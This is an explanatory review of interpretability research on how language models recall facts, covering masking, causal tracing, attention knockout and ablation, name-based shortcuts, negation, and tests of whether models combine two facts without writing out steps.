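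Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give a small example of this problem in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then tests it on the special marker for a blank. No training example for this task contained the marker, so the model hasn't learned how to classify it. Its output will depend largely on its starting point, including the random numbers that set some of its initial weights. People expect a masking test to show what a model learned from data, but the result here mostly reflects accidents of how the model was built.

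They then compared five ways of removing words from the input of BERT and RoBERTa models trained to classify text. They removed the same words each time, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. Replacing the words with the blank marker, or blocking the model's attention to them, lowered accuracy the least. Deleting the words lowered it by up to 4.7 points more. Having another model fill the gaps with plausible words produced the most natural text, but accuracy was often more than ten points lower than with the best method, probably because the new words add their own meaning. For example, the gap in "The film was ___" might be filled with "dull" as easily as "superb".

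Their remedy was to train the models on masked text as well, which improved accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between methods. This makes sense for a classifier that researchers are training anyway, but it is less useful for studying how a finished model answers factual questions, because the extra training could change the behaviour under study. Most current models only predict the next word and were not originally trained with a blank marker, so testers have to use ordinary words to hide the subject. The table compares three ways of doing this for the Olympics question.

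| Method | New opening | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | In the year | Adds no information | Ungrammatical |
| Generic noun | In the year the person was born | Grammatical, and keeps the relation | Refers to a person nobody has mentioned |
| Invented name | In the year Balo Windhair was born | Has the same form as the original | The name may contain cues of its own |

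Deletion is the least convincing of the three when it breaks the sentence, as it does here. It works better when the remaining text is grammatical, as in "The spouse of the performer is". A generic noun keeps the sentence grammatical, but a model trained to be helpful may reasonably ask which person is meant, so the tester doesn't learn what it would guess for a name it only half recognised.

An invented name avoids this problem because the question still looks real. But no name is entirely neutral, as GPT-2 XL's answers about invented people showed. A first name can suggest a generation as well as a country, which matters when the question depends on a year of birth. Wang and Song matched each invented name to the real person's apparent region and gender. This is right for testing whether a model recognises someone famous, but it preserves the cues in the name. A tester would need invented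 names from many places and periods to find out what the wording alone suggests.

If the test uses many names, the rule for discarding questions shouldn't rely on a single match with the right answer. When a model gives a different country for each of ten invented people, one of the countries may well be right by luck. It would be fairer to count how often the right answer comes up across the ten and discard the question only if the model gives it repeatedly.

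## What does switching off parts of the model show?

Changing or hiding part of a question shows how a model's answers vary, but not how the model produces them. Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can also switch off parts of the calculation. If the model stops answering "Sweden" for Astrid Lindgren when one part is off, that part contributed to the answer. Researchers can then check whether recall and shortcuts depend on different parts. Outside researchers can do this only with open models, so most of the evidence comes from fairly small ones.

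### The parts of a model

Most language models are transformers. A transformer represents each word of the text as a long list of numbers, the word's hidden state, and updates these states in a series of layers. (Strictly, it has one state per token, and a long name may consist of several tokens.) Each layer contains two kinds of part:

- Attention heads move information between words. In "Astrid Lindgren was born in", the model predicts the next word from the state of "in", and information about Lindgren can reach that state only through attention heads.
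- A feed-forward block processes the state of each word separately.

Both add their output to the existing state:

hᵢ(l) = hᵢ(l−1) + aᵢ(l) + mᵢ(l)

Here hᵢ(l) is the state of word i after layer l, aᵢ(l) is what the attention heads add, and mᵢ(l) is what the feed-forward block adds. Because the model adds these outputs together, a researcher can remove or replace one and the model will still produce an answer.

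### Three ways to intervene

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which damages the subject and then repairs one internal state. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", it works as follows:

1. Run the model normally and record all the hidden states.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". "Seattle" usually becomes much less likely.
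3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the original state of one word at one layer, and let the calculation continue from there.

The total effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the normal run minus its probability in the noisy run. The indirect effect of a state is the probability after restoring that state minus the probability in the noisy run. If the probability were 60% in the normal run, 10% in the noisy run and 35% after restoring one state, the total effect would be 50 percentage points and the indirect effect 25, so restoring that state would recover half of the lost probability.

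Across 1,000 facts, the average total effect in GPT-2 XL was 18.6 points. Restoring the state of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only what the feed-forward blocks had added at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

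Attention knockout stops one word from drawing directly on another. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used it to block the last word of a question from drawing on chosen earlier words, over nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 XL. Blocking the subject lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%, and blocking the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%. The relation mattered in earlier layers than the subject did. Because knockout blocks only the direct path, the last word may still get information about the subject through a word in between.

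Geva and colleagues also translated the subject's hidden state into words. For "Iron Man", the closest words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". They propose that feed-forward blocks add many associations to the subject, and attention heads then use the relation to pick one. If that is right, the subject-object cue could arise when the relation has too little influence and the model answers with the strongest association.

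The third method, ablation, replaces a part's output with zeros (zero ablation), with its average output over a set of reference texts (mean ablation), or with its output on a different text (resample ablation). Mean ablation therefore keeps whatever the part does on every text and removes only what is specific to the current text.

### Recall, shortcuts and guesses inside the model

Geva and colleagues based their GPT-2 XL results on 1,209 CounterFact questions that the model answers correctly. Saynova and colleagues examined the same questions and found surface cues that could explain 510 of the answers. About 365 of the 1,209 questions concern subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the fact, and roughly half of these are among the 510. Only about 478 questions have neither problem. Results averaged over all 1,209 may therefore reflect a mixture of recall and shortcuts.

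Saynova and colleagues developed a method called PRISM to separate the two. It sorts a model's completions by three criteria:

- Fact completion: does the sentence call for a fact, and is the model's answer of the right type?
- Confidence: is the answer among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the question?
- No dependence on heuristics: is the answer free of surface cues, and is the fact one that the model has probably memorised?

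For the last criterion, they checked for overlap between the subject and the answer, for names that suggest a place, and for prompt bias. To detect prompt bias, they replaced the subject with a word such as "He" or "It" and checked whether the same answer still appeared in the model's top ten. They estimated memorisation from Wikipedia page views in 2019, with a threshold of 1,000.

The criteria define four scenarios, shown here with completions by GPT-2 XL:

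| Scenario | Subject | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | taken from a Wikipedia sentence | the next word is not a fact | Nara also enjoyed success in → the |
| Guesswork | real but obscure | right type of answer, but in the top three for only one wording | Sonar Kollektiv originated in → Russia (correct: Berlin) |
| Heuristics | invented | confident, with one kind of cue | Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of → Ukraine |
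| Exact fact recall | real and better known | confident and correct, with no detected cue | Thomas Ong is a citizen of → Singapore |

They built separate datasets for GPT-2 XL and for two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, because models differ in what they know and which cues they use. They then repeated the earlier experiments on each scenario.

In causal tracing, only exact recall clearly showed the pattern Meng and colleagues found, with a peak in the middle feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token. For guesses and generic sentences, the important states were in the late layers at the last word of the prompt. For heuristics, no position stood out. Both Llama 2 models gave essentially the same results.

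Attention knockout also separated the scenarios. The table shows roughly how far the probability of GPT-2 XL's answer fell.

| Scenario | Path from subject cut | Path from other words cut |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | almost no drop | 20% |
| Generic language modelling | 7% | 50% |

Geva and colleagues reported a 60% drop for the subject, which lies between the figures for recall and guesswork, as expected from a mixture. Saynova and colleagues also deliberately mixed 330 examples of recall, 340 of heuristics and 330 of guesswork. Causal tracing on this mixture again pointed to the middle feed-forward blocks, although two thirds of the examples did not show this pattern by themselves. Recalled answers may dominate the average because the model gives them higher probabilities.

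The heuristics scenario combines different cues. When Saynova and colleagues separated them, cutting the path from the subject slightly lowered the probability of answers based on a name but raised the probability of answers based on prompt bias. These effects partly cancel, so the subject may have mattered even though the combined results show almost no drop.

The total effect alone can reveal some shortcuts. For 22 of the 1,209 CounterFact questions, adding noise to the subject made the original answer more likely, and 18 of those showed signs of prompt bias. For another 37, the noise lowered the answer's probability by less than 40%. One of these, about which sport someone plays, ended in "the sport of ice", so the model hardly needed the name to answer "hockey".

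Saynova and colleagues then trained a small neural network to identify the scenario from the causal-tracing results. Its accuracy was 78% for Llama 2 7B, 74% for Llama 2 13B and 73% for GPT-2 XL (72% in the paper's main text), compared with 25% for random guessing. For GPT-2 XL, it misclassified 21% of the recall examples as heuristics and 11% of the heuristics examples as recall. The recall examples for that model came from only 191 facts, each worded in several ways, so the same facts could have appeared in both the training and test data unless the researchers kept all wordings of a fact together.

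### What the invented names change

The invented names make it almost certain that the model is not recalling a fact about the subject, but they also remove anything else it might know about the subject. The model has probably read about the subjects in the recall examples, while the subjects in the heuristics examples do not exist. The differences inside the model could therefore reflect whether a name is familiar, rather than whether the model is recalling a fact or using a shortcut, and the small neural network may have learned to detect familiarity.

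This matters for Lindgren, a well-known person with a Swedish-sounding name. A model might have many stored associations with her and still answer "Sweden" because of how the name sounds. PRISM's heuristics examples include no such cases because the people in them are invented, and its filters are meant to keep such cases out of the recall examples.

Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their filters miss some answers based on shortcuts. One of their recall examples is "Shibuya-kei, that was created in", completed with "Japan". Shibuya-kei sounds Japanese, but the name filter covers only people. They also report signs of name-based answers for subjects that are not people. The filters found no cue in 1,771 of the confident answers that GPT-2 XL gave about invented subjects. For example, the model connected the invented "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer.

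The usual pattern for recall, a peak in the feed-forward blocks, may not hold for every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention layers contributed more to recall than feed-forward blocks did in Qwen-based models. However, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the usual pattern in four models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. So a missing peak is not enough to show that a new model is using a shortcut.

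### Attention that overrides "not"

Later work avoids the problem of invented names by comparing questions that differ in only one respect. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, used pairs such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They wrote 162 questions in four formats each and tested six open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They counted a model as correct if it scored the right answer above the wrong one, such as "dog" above "frog" for the negated sentence.

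The models were right on 92% to 97% of the positive sentences but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. Yet adding "not" shifted the scores in the right direction in at least 95% of the pairs. The models had processed the negation, but its effect was usually too weak to change their preference.

To find out what was interfering with it, Zhou and colleagues disabled attention from a chosen layer through the last one by letting each word draw only on itself and the first token, a start marker that carries no meaning. They also tried skipping the later layers and reading an answer from an intermediate state. The table gives each model's normal accuracy on the negated sentences and the gain from each change, in percentage points.

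| Model | Normal accuracy (%) | Gain with late attention disabled | Gain with later layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.1 | 45.2 | +20.7 | +16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.5 | +17.3 | +3.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 49.7 | +16.4 | +10.0 |
| OLMo 2 | 54.0 | +14.7 | +7.6 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7 | +8.5 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6 | +7.8 | +1.8 |

Disabling late attention raised accuracy by 8 to 21 points, and accuracy on the positive sentences stayed close to normal. The gains are probably slightly overestimated, because Zhou and colleagues chose the best starting layer for each model using the same questions they used to score it. About a third of the negated answers were still wrong.

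They also disabled attention in Llama 3.1 8B, a few layers at a time. Accuracy on negated sentences fell sharply when the disabled layers were around layer 14 and rose when they were around layer 17. Translating the attention output around layer 14 into words often gave a suitable alternative, such as "solid" for "not gas". So the model does work out what "not gas" means, but attention a few layers later still favours the original answer.

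This is strong evidence of a conflict inside the model, but weaker evidence about what causes it. Zhou and colleagues call the responsible parts shortcut attention heads and suggest that the cue is co-occurrence, but they did not check this by counting words in the training text. As in the earlier tests of negation, the model could equally have recalled a fact and ignored the "not". They also disabled all the heads in a layer together, so the results identify layers rather than particular heads.

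### Name shortcuts, planted and found

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced a shortcut to particular attention heads. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and planted a shortcut in the training data by making one actor's name appear only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names were in about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, yet the model learned to rely on them. Its accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original actor's name to 54% with the name it had learned to link with negative reviews. On negative reviews, the name linked with positive reviews lowered its accuracy from 70% to 33%.

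Eshuijs and colleagues then replaced the outputs of individual parts of the model with those it produced for the same review with a neutral name. One attention head in the last layer had the largest effect, and two in the layer before had smaller effects. These heads relied heavily on the actor's name and directly favoured one label. When they ablated the heads, a misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30. Accuracy on reviews with the original names barely changed (−0.3 points on positive reviews and +0.6 on negative ones).

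The ablation worked less well for one of the actors. The name linked with positive reviews still lowered the model's score on negative reviews by about 11 points afterward, while the other name lowered its score on positive reviews by less than one point. The researchers had also planted this shortcut themselves, with one name per label, which probably made it unusually easy to find and remove.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied a shortcut they had not planted. Laya, a model with 421 million parameters, reads a text and chooses among options, each with a short name and a one-sentence description. As in factual question answering, the model can rely on a surface cue or on what the question specifies, though it does not answer from stored facts. Khan and colleagues moved each name onto another option's description. For a message about a wrong charge, the option described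 as dealing with charges is still right, even if its name is now "technical". The released model followed the misplaced name on 53% of 951 questions, and a version they had trained further did so on 59%.

The researchers examined the further-trained version most closely. Laya's answer depends on the state of a marker in front of each option, so they used attention knockout to cut the path from each option's name to its marker. Cutting it in layers 14 to 17 of 28 reduced the share of answers that followed the name from 66.9% to 16.2% on a sample of 320 questions. They also ablated the model's 448 attention heads one at a time, ranked them by effect, and removed the highest-ranked ones together.

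The table shows results for two sets of options that were not used to choose the layers or heads, along with accuracy when all names were in their usual places.

| Intervention | Follows misplaced name (%) | Accuracy with usual names (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 90.3 |
| Path from names cut, layers 14–17 | 19.4 | 90.0 |
| Path from descriptions cut, layers 14–17 | 90.6 | 88.4 |
| Top 10 heads ablated | 66.9 | 87.5 |
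| Top 80 heads ablated | 29.4 | 41.9 |
| 80 random heads ablated (average) | 66.8 | 85.2 |

Cutting other paths, such as those from the question or the other options, changed the shortcut rate by no more than about 6 points in any group of four layers. The large drop is therefore unlikely to be just a side effect of damaging the model.

No single head was responsible for the shortcut. The largest effect of removing one head was 8.8 points, measured on only 80 questions, and the top ten heads accounted for 29% of the summed effect. Removing 80 heads reduced the shortcut but also severely reduced the model's ordinary accuracy, so some of the reduction in the shortcut may only reflect general damage to the model. How heavily a head drew on the names did not predict its importance (the rank correlation was 0.01).

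Even the cut that seemed harmless, in layers 14 to 17, lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 61.5% with the usual names but no descriptions. The names are useful when nothing contradicts them, but the cut removes them whether they are useful or misleading.

Khan and colleagues also tested a version of the model trained on examples with misplaced names. It followed misplaced names only 11.2% of the time, but the rate rose to 55.9% when they cut the path from the descriptions in the same four layers. They conclude that the training left the influence of names in place but made the descriptions strong enough to outweigh it. This seems right, though some return to names is unavoidable, because without the descriptions the name is most of what distinguishes the options.

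The researchers wrote down twelve predictions before the experiments, and nine were wrong. For example, they expected the model to use the names in the first third of its layers, and they expected a few attention heads to produce most of the shortcut behavior. Researchers evidently cannot yet predict where a shortcut will be, even in a small model.

### When other parts compensate

An ablation can make an important part look unimportant if other parts make up for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer during factual recall caused another to compensate. It also found late feed-forward blocks that lower the probability of whichever answer is currently ranked highest. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found imperfect, noisy compensation for the loss of single attention heads in several models.

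This compensation can come from the loss of an opposing influence that was already there, rather than from a backup that starts working only after the damage. Suppose that one head adds 10 points to the score of "Sweden" and a later part always takes away 40% of whatever that head added. Removing the head lowers the score by only 6 points, because the 4-point subtraction disappears too. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that compensation works this way.

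In both cases, a small effect is poor evidence that a part does not matter. Khan and colleagues found that no single head carries Laya's name shortcut, but other heads may have compensated for each one they removed. Eshuijs and colleagues likewise warn that later heads can take over from removed ones. A large effect is harder to explain away, since compensation would normally make it smaller. The drop from 75.0% to 19.4% in Laya is therefore much more informative than the weak effects of its individual heads.

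One response is to remove several parts together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for heads that become more important once the main ones are removed. Its scores correlated positively with a direct measure of compensation in 11 of 12 tests. But removing more parts also does more general damage, as with the 80 heads in Laya.

### Zero is not neutral

The result of an ablation can also depend on what replaces the missing output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a part's output. Later parts have adapted to the outputs they normally receive, so a zero can disrupt them even if the removed part carried no relevant information. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a reduced model needed more of its parts to perform well under zero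 ablation than under mean ablation.

Some studies have found large disagreements between ablation methods. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested circuits, sets of parts that are supposed to be enough for a task, by ablating everything else. With mean ablation, the circuits kept 14% to 68% accuracy, but with zero ablation, performance in the larger models collapsed almost completely. Resample ablation gave a small sign that circuits specialise in particular kinds of input, but this effect was not statistically significant with mean ablation and reversed in two models with zero ablation. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) found that zero and mean ablation gave similar results for some text-editing operations and different results for others.

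To check whether the ablation method mattered, Khan and colleagues also ablated their top ten heads with zeros. This left the shortcut at 65.0%, close to the 66.9% with mean ablation. Zhou and colleagues' two methods both improved accuracy on negated sentences, but for Llama 3.1 the gain was 17 points with one and 3 with the other. Both of Zhou and colleagues' results support the existence of competing influences, but any estimate of their size depends on the method used.

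### Parts that serve both recall and shortcuts

A part that carries a shortcut may also be needed for correct answers. The late attention that misleads models on negated sentences contributes to their accuracy on positive ones, and the path that misleads Laya helps it when the descriptions are missing. In a factual question, the same head might pass on "Sweden" whether the association came from Lindgren's biography or the sound of her name. Ablating that head would remove both routes to the answer, so the result would look the same whether the model had recalled the fact or guessed.

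To tell the two apart, researchers need to run the same ablation on questions where the cue gives the right answer and on questions where it gives the wrong one. If removing a head corrects the answer for someone with a Swedish-sounding name who was born in Minnesota, and doesn't change the answer for Lindgren, the head probably carries the shortcut and the model can recall Lindgren's birthplace without that shortcut. If both answers change to something wrong, the head probably has a more general function. PRISM's heuristics examples can't provide this comparison because they use invented people, who have no correct birthplace.

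## When a question needs two facts, does the model combine them?

Some questions need two stored facts, linked by something the question doesn't name. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a person recalls that John Lennon performed the song and that he was married to Yoko Ono. A model could do the same, or it could answer "Yoko Ono" because her name often appears near the song's title. The difference particularly interests AI safety researchers because a model that can combine facts internally can reason without leaving written steps for people to check.

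### Two facts or one direct link

A two-step question has a simple formal structure. Let e1 be the subject that the question names, and treat each relation as a function that turns one item into another:

r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3, so r2(r1(e1)) = e3

In the example, e1 is *Imagine*, r1 is "performer", e2 (the bridge entity) is John Lennon, r2 is "spouse" and e3 is Yoko Ono. In latent reasoning, the model identifies Lennon internally and uses him to identify Ono before it writes anything. In a chain of thought, it writes "Lennon" first and then has to answer a question about only one fact.

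A model may have a direct link from the entity in the question (e1) to the answer (e3) that skips the entity connecting them (e2). This is the subject-object cue in a longer question, and it gives the same answer as reasoning until one of the facts changes. Suppose the question asks for the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*. If Elton John had performed the song, a model that combined the facts would answer "David Furnish", Elton John's husband, while a model with a direct link would still answer "Yoko Ono".

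Knowledge editing can help test whether a model combines facts. Researchers alter some of the model's internal numbers so that it gives a new answer to one factual question, then check whether answers that depend on that fact change too. Often they don't. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to name the new president and could already say whom that person married, but can't name the president's spouse. According to *Opening the Black Box*, Ju and colleagues (2024) traced failures of this kind to individual units in the model that link the first item directly to the last. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier work in which models still answered some multi-step questions after researchers had removed the first fact.

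If an edited model answers "David Furnish", it has almost certainly combined the new fact with an old one. It is harder to interpret a model that still answers "Yoko Ono". The model may have a direct link to that answer, or the edit may have changed only its answer to the simple question of who performed the song, and not the association it uses for the longer question.

### Questions whose first and last items never met

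Most researchers leave the model unchanged and look for questions where a direct link is unlikely. The question about Scarlett Johansson's birth year and the Olympics comes from SOCRATES, a dataset Yang and colleagues built for this purpose. They were left with 7,232 questions after searching for documents that mention the first and last items together and using masking to remove easy guesses.

They scored 41 models by composability, which counts only the questions where a model gets both single facts right when asked about them separately:

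composability = (two-step questions answered correctly, with both facts known) ÷ (all two-step questions with both facts known)

If a model has learned both facts needed for 500 combined questions and answers 40 of those questions correctly, its composability is 8%. The measure excludes questions for which the model hasn't learned both facts, because a model that has never learned when Johansson was born will fail a question that depends on that date, however well it combines facts.

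GPT-4o scored 7.6% when it had to answer immediately and 92.8% when it wrote its steps first. It therefore knew the facts and understood the questions, but struggled to combine the facts without writing. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the dataset is still the most careful attempt to remove direct links between real facts.

The results also depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. When it was a country, the best models scored over 80%, but when it was a year, as in the Johansson question, they scored about 6%. One possible reason is that there are only about 200 countries, so a model with a vague idea of the right one has a good chance of picking it. A vague idea of a birth year is nearly useless, since the 1988 Olympics were in a different country from the 1984 Olympics. Because scores vary so much by entity type, a single average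 for "two-step reasoning" depends as much on the mix of questions as on the model.

Older datasets did less to exclude shortcuts. In 2023, Press and colleagues introduced Compositional Celebrities, which contains questions such as what the calling code of Frida Kahlo's birthplace is. They used it to measure the "compositionality gap", which is 100% minus composability. Yang and colleagues count about 85% of the dataset as open to shortcuts. For example, Mexico has printed Kahlo's portrait on a banknote, so a model asked for the currency of her birthplace could associate "Kahlo" directly with "peso".

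The search can't rule out every direct link. The training text of models like GPT-4o is secret, so the 4.8 billion documents searched are only a stand-in for it. Two names that never appear together in those documents may do so elsewhere or under another spelling. But a few missed documents are unlikely to explain a score above 80%. The country results are good evidence that some models in 2024 could combine facts internally, at least when the bridge entity was an easy one.

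### What newer models can do

Models have become much better at answering without writing out steps. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. They estimate that GPT-5.5 correctly answers half of the questions that take a person about three minutes, and that the equivalent time for frontier models has doubled roughly every year since 2019. The benchmarks cover mathematics, coding and many other tasks, including some plain recall, so the trend doesn't specifically measure how well models combine facts.

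They were extending research by Ryan Greenblatt, whose January 2026 tests do concern combining facts. One of his two-step questions asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Another asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The models had to answer immediately, and the table shows the percentage they got right.

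| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (best setting) | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60 | 34 |

The filler was a count from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers contain no useful information, but processing them lets the model do more internal computation before it answers. With four steps, every model scored at or near chance.

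To limit guessing, Greenblatt used types of questions that each have many possible answers, so a model that always gave the most common one would score below 5%. The same holds for the bridge entities. He also avoided descriptions that work almost as names, such as "the 17th US president", which is so commonly used to introduce Andrew Johnson that a model may not need a separate step to identify him.

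He relied on combining facts that have little to do with each other, and did not search any training text to check whether they appeared together. This is convincing for the question about rubidium, since few documents can mention both rubidium and the winner of the 1937 literature prize. It is less convincing for his two-step question asking for the motto of the 35th state to join the United States. An encyclopedia article on West Virginia is likely to give both its place in the order and its motto, so a model could have learned a direct link between them. Some of the 60% may come from questions like this one, but weaker models could have learned the same links, and they did very badly.

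There is a further doubt about Gemini 3 Pro alone, because users can't turn off its reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. He estimated a little under a 10% chance that undisclosed reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

In a related experiment, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time when it had to add two numerical facts, such as the atomic number of one element and the age at which someone died. It was right only 36% of the time when it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum of two such facts. The model can look up the two numbers in parallel, but it needs their sum before it can look up the element. Recalling several facts at once therefore seems much easier than using one result to find the next, although the comparison isn't exact because the harder set left out atomic numbers as starting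 facts.

OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra can handle longer chains. In an informal comparison on 24 hand-written prompts, it was never worse than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and was often far better. One series of questions asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one who gave his name to a certain city's airport. The questions differ only in how they identify the city:

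| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra (% correct) | GPT-5.6 Sol (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100 | 30 |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Astra's steady decline across the four versions suggests that it was trying to follow the chain. Few international airports are named after inventors, so a model could perhaps skip the city and guess the inventor from the rest of the question. A model that did only this should do about equally well on all four versions, unless the longer descriptions confused it. Each figure comes from asking the same question 20 or 50 times, so the table shows how reliably the models answer these four questions, not how well they would answer others.

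The percentages from these tests, such as Gemini 3 Pro's 60%, aren't comparable to those from SOCRATES, such as GPT-4o's 7.6%. Composability leaves out questions where the model lacks a fact, while Greenblatt's scores count every question. His questions also use different kinds of fact, and some require arithmetic. The evidence of progress comes from comparing models on the same questions, as with GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro in the first table and Sol and Astra in the second.

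### Facts in memory and facts in the prompt

A model that fails a two-step question may be unable to combine two facts at all, or it may only be unable to combine facts it has to retrieve from memory. Detkov and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by asking the same kinds of question under different conditions. They built questions from chains of one to six Wikidata facts, such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?", and tested large open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with reasoning turned off.

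In the memory condition, the models saw only the question, and the researchers used only chains where the model could correctly answer a separate question about each fact. In the prompt condition, the researchers stated all the facts but replaced the real names with invented ones, and mixed in 16 other chains with the same relations. The invented names made the models' stored knowledge useless, and the other chains meant a model couldn't just pick the only answer of the right type.

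When a question needed two facts, all the models scored 100% if the facts were in the prompt, but only 37% to 64% if they had to recall them from memory. With four or more facts, no model scored above 12% from memory. So these models can combine two facts without writing anything, and most of their difficulty comes from having to retrieve the facts as well.

Their protection against direct links is weaker than SOCRATES's. They removed a chain if Wikidata had a direct connection between items that weren't neighbours in the chain, or if an item's name appeared in the name of an earlier one. But two items can appear together in thousands of documents without being connected in Wikidata. A model can also narrow down an answer without knowing the bridge entity. For example, *Jaws* came out in 1975, so its director was probably born between about 1915 and 1950. A guess from that range would seldom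 give the exact year, but the 37% to 64% may still be somewhat too high as a measure of reasoning.

On long chains, the models did best when the prompt stated the facts under their real names. With six facts, they scored 36% to 71%, compared with 4% to 29% when the prompt used invented names and 2% to 6% when they answered from memory. Detkov and colleagues attribute this to the models using the prompt and their memory together. That may be right, but real names also bring back any direct associations between the items, so the improvement may not all come from better reasoning.

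Success with facts in the prompt also depends on the form of the task. In a second test, Detkov and colleagues gave models from the same three families a list of connections among 50 to 60 randomly labelled points and asked them to name any point exactly two connections away from a given point. The models succeeded 9% to 40% of the time. A point chosen at random would be right about one time in seven, so the lowest scores may reflect no ability. This task is harder than following a chain of facts because each point has several neighbours and the model must also rule out points that can be reached in fewer connections.

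Smaller models can fail even on very easy questions. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch, with up to 8 billion parameters, and tested them before any post-training. The prompt gave the birth years of three people and then matched three more people to them by birth year. For example, a prompt might include the facts that Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, followed by a question about Bob's birth year. Picking one of the three years at random would score 33.3%.

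All the models could repeat a birth year stated directly in the prompt, with accuracy above 99%. On the two-step version, most scored within five percentage points of random guessing. Only the largest standard transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu inserted 500 tokens of unrelated text. The task doesn't depend on stored facts, so the result doesn't bear on direct links. It does show that models have to learn to combine two statements separately from learning to find one, and that a trillion tokens of ordinary text may barely be enough for them to learn it.

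### Teaching models invented facts

A researcher who invents the facts knows exactly what the model has read about them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 sets of facts, each with a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They trained four existing models on the single facts, in 30 wordings each and always in separate documents. For 450 of the sets, the training also included the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, with and without written steps, so that the models could learn how to combine the facts. They tested the models on the other 243 sets.

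The models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure probabilities, the right city was no more probable than a city taken from another question.

Despite this result, models can combine some facts internally, so their successes with real facts need not come from shortcuts. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B only the first fact, such as an invented person's favourite programming language. The second, such as who created that language, came from the model's earlier training. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled the new facts almost perfectly and the old ones about 65% of the time. Without written steps, it answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly, well above chance. Its recall of the old facts limited its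 possible score to about 65%, so 20% is close to a third of the maximum.

Balesni and colleagues write that shortcuts can't produce above-chance results in this design. This seems right for most of the sets, because a favourite programming language can't be inferred from a name, but it is too strong for at least one. Their invented people include Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, who was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. A model could answer questions about her country of birth from her name, just as it could with Astrid Lindgren. Asking the same questions before teaching the model about these people would show how much such names contribute.

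The models also succeeded with two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document, but this is much weaker evidence of reasoning. Balesni and colleagues point out that a document that mentions Russ, Hay and Showing teaches the model to predict Showing directly from Russ. Putting the facts together may therefore have created the shortcut that the invented facts were meant to exclude.

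It is unclear why a model can combine a newly taught fact with an old one but can't combine two new facts taught separately. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model learns the bridge entity in two different forms. When it learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input. Writing "Hay" down turns the output into an input, but if the model answers without writing it down, the two forms may not match. This alone doesn't explain why new facts combine with old ones. Perhaps a programming language that appears in thousands of documents, in many different roles, has a form that works as both output and input.

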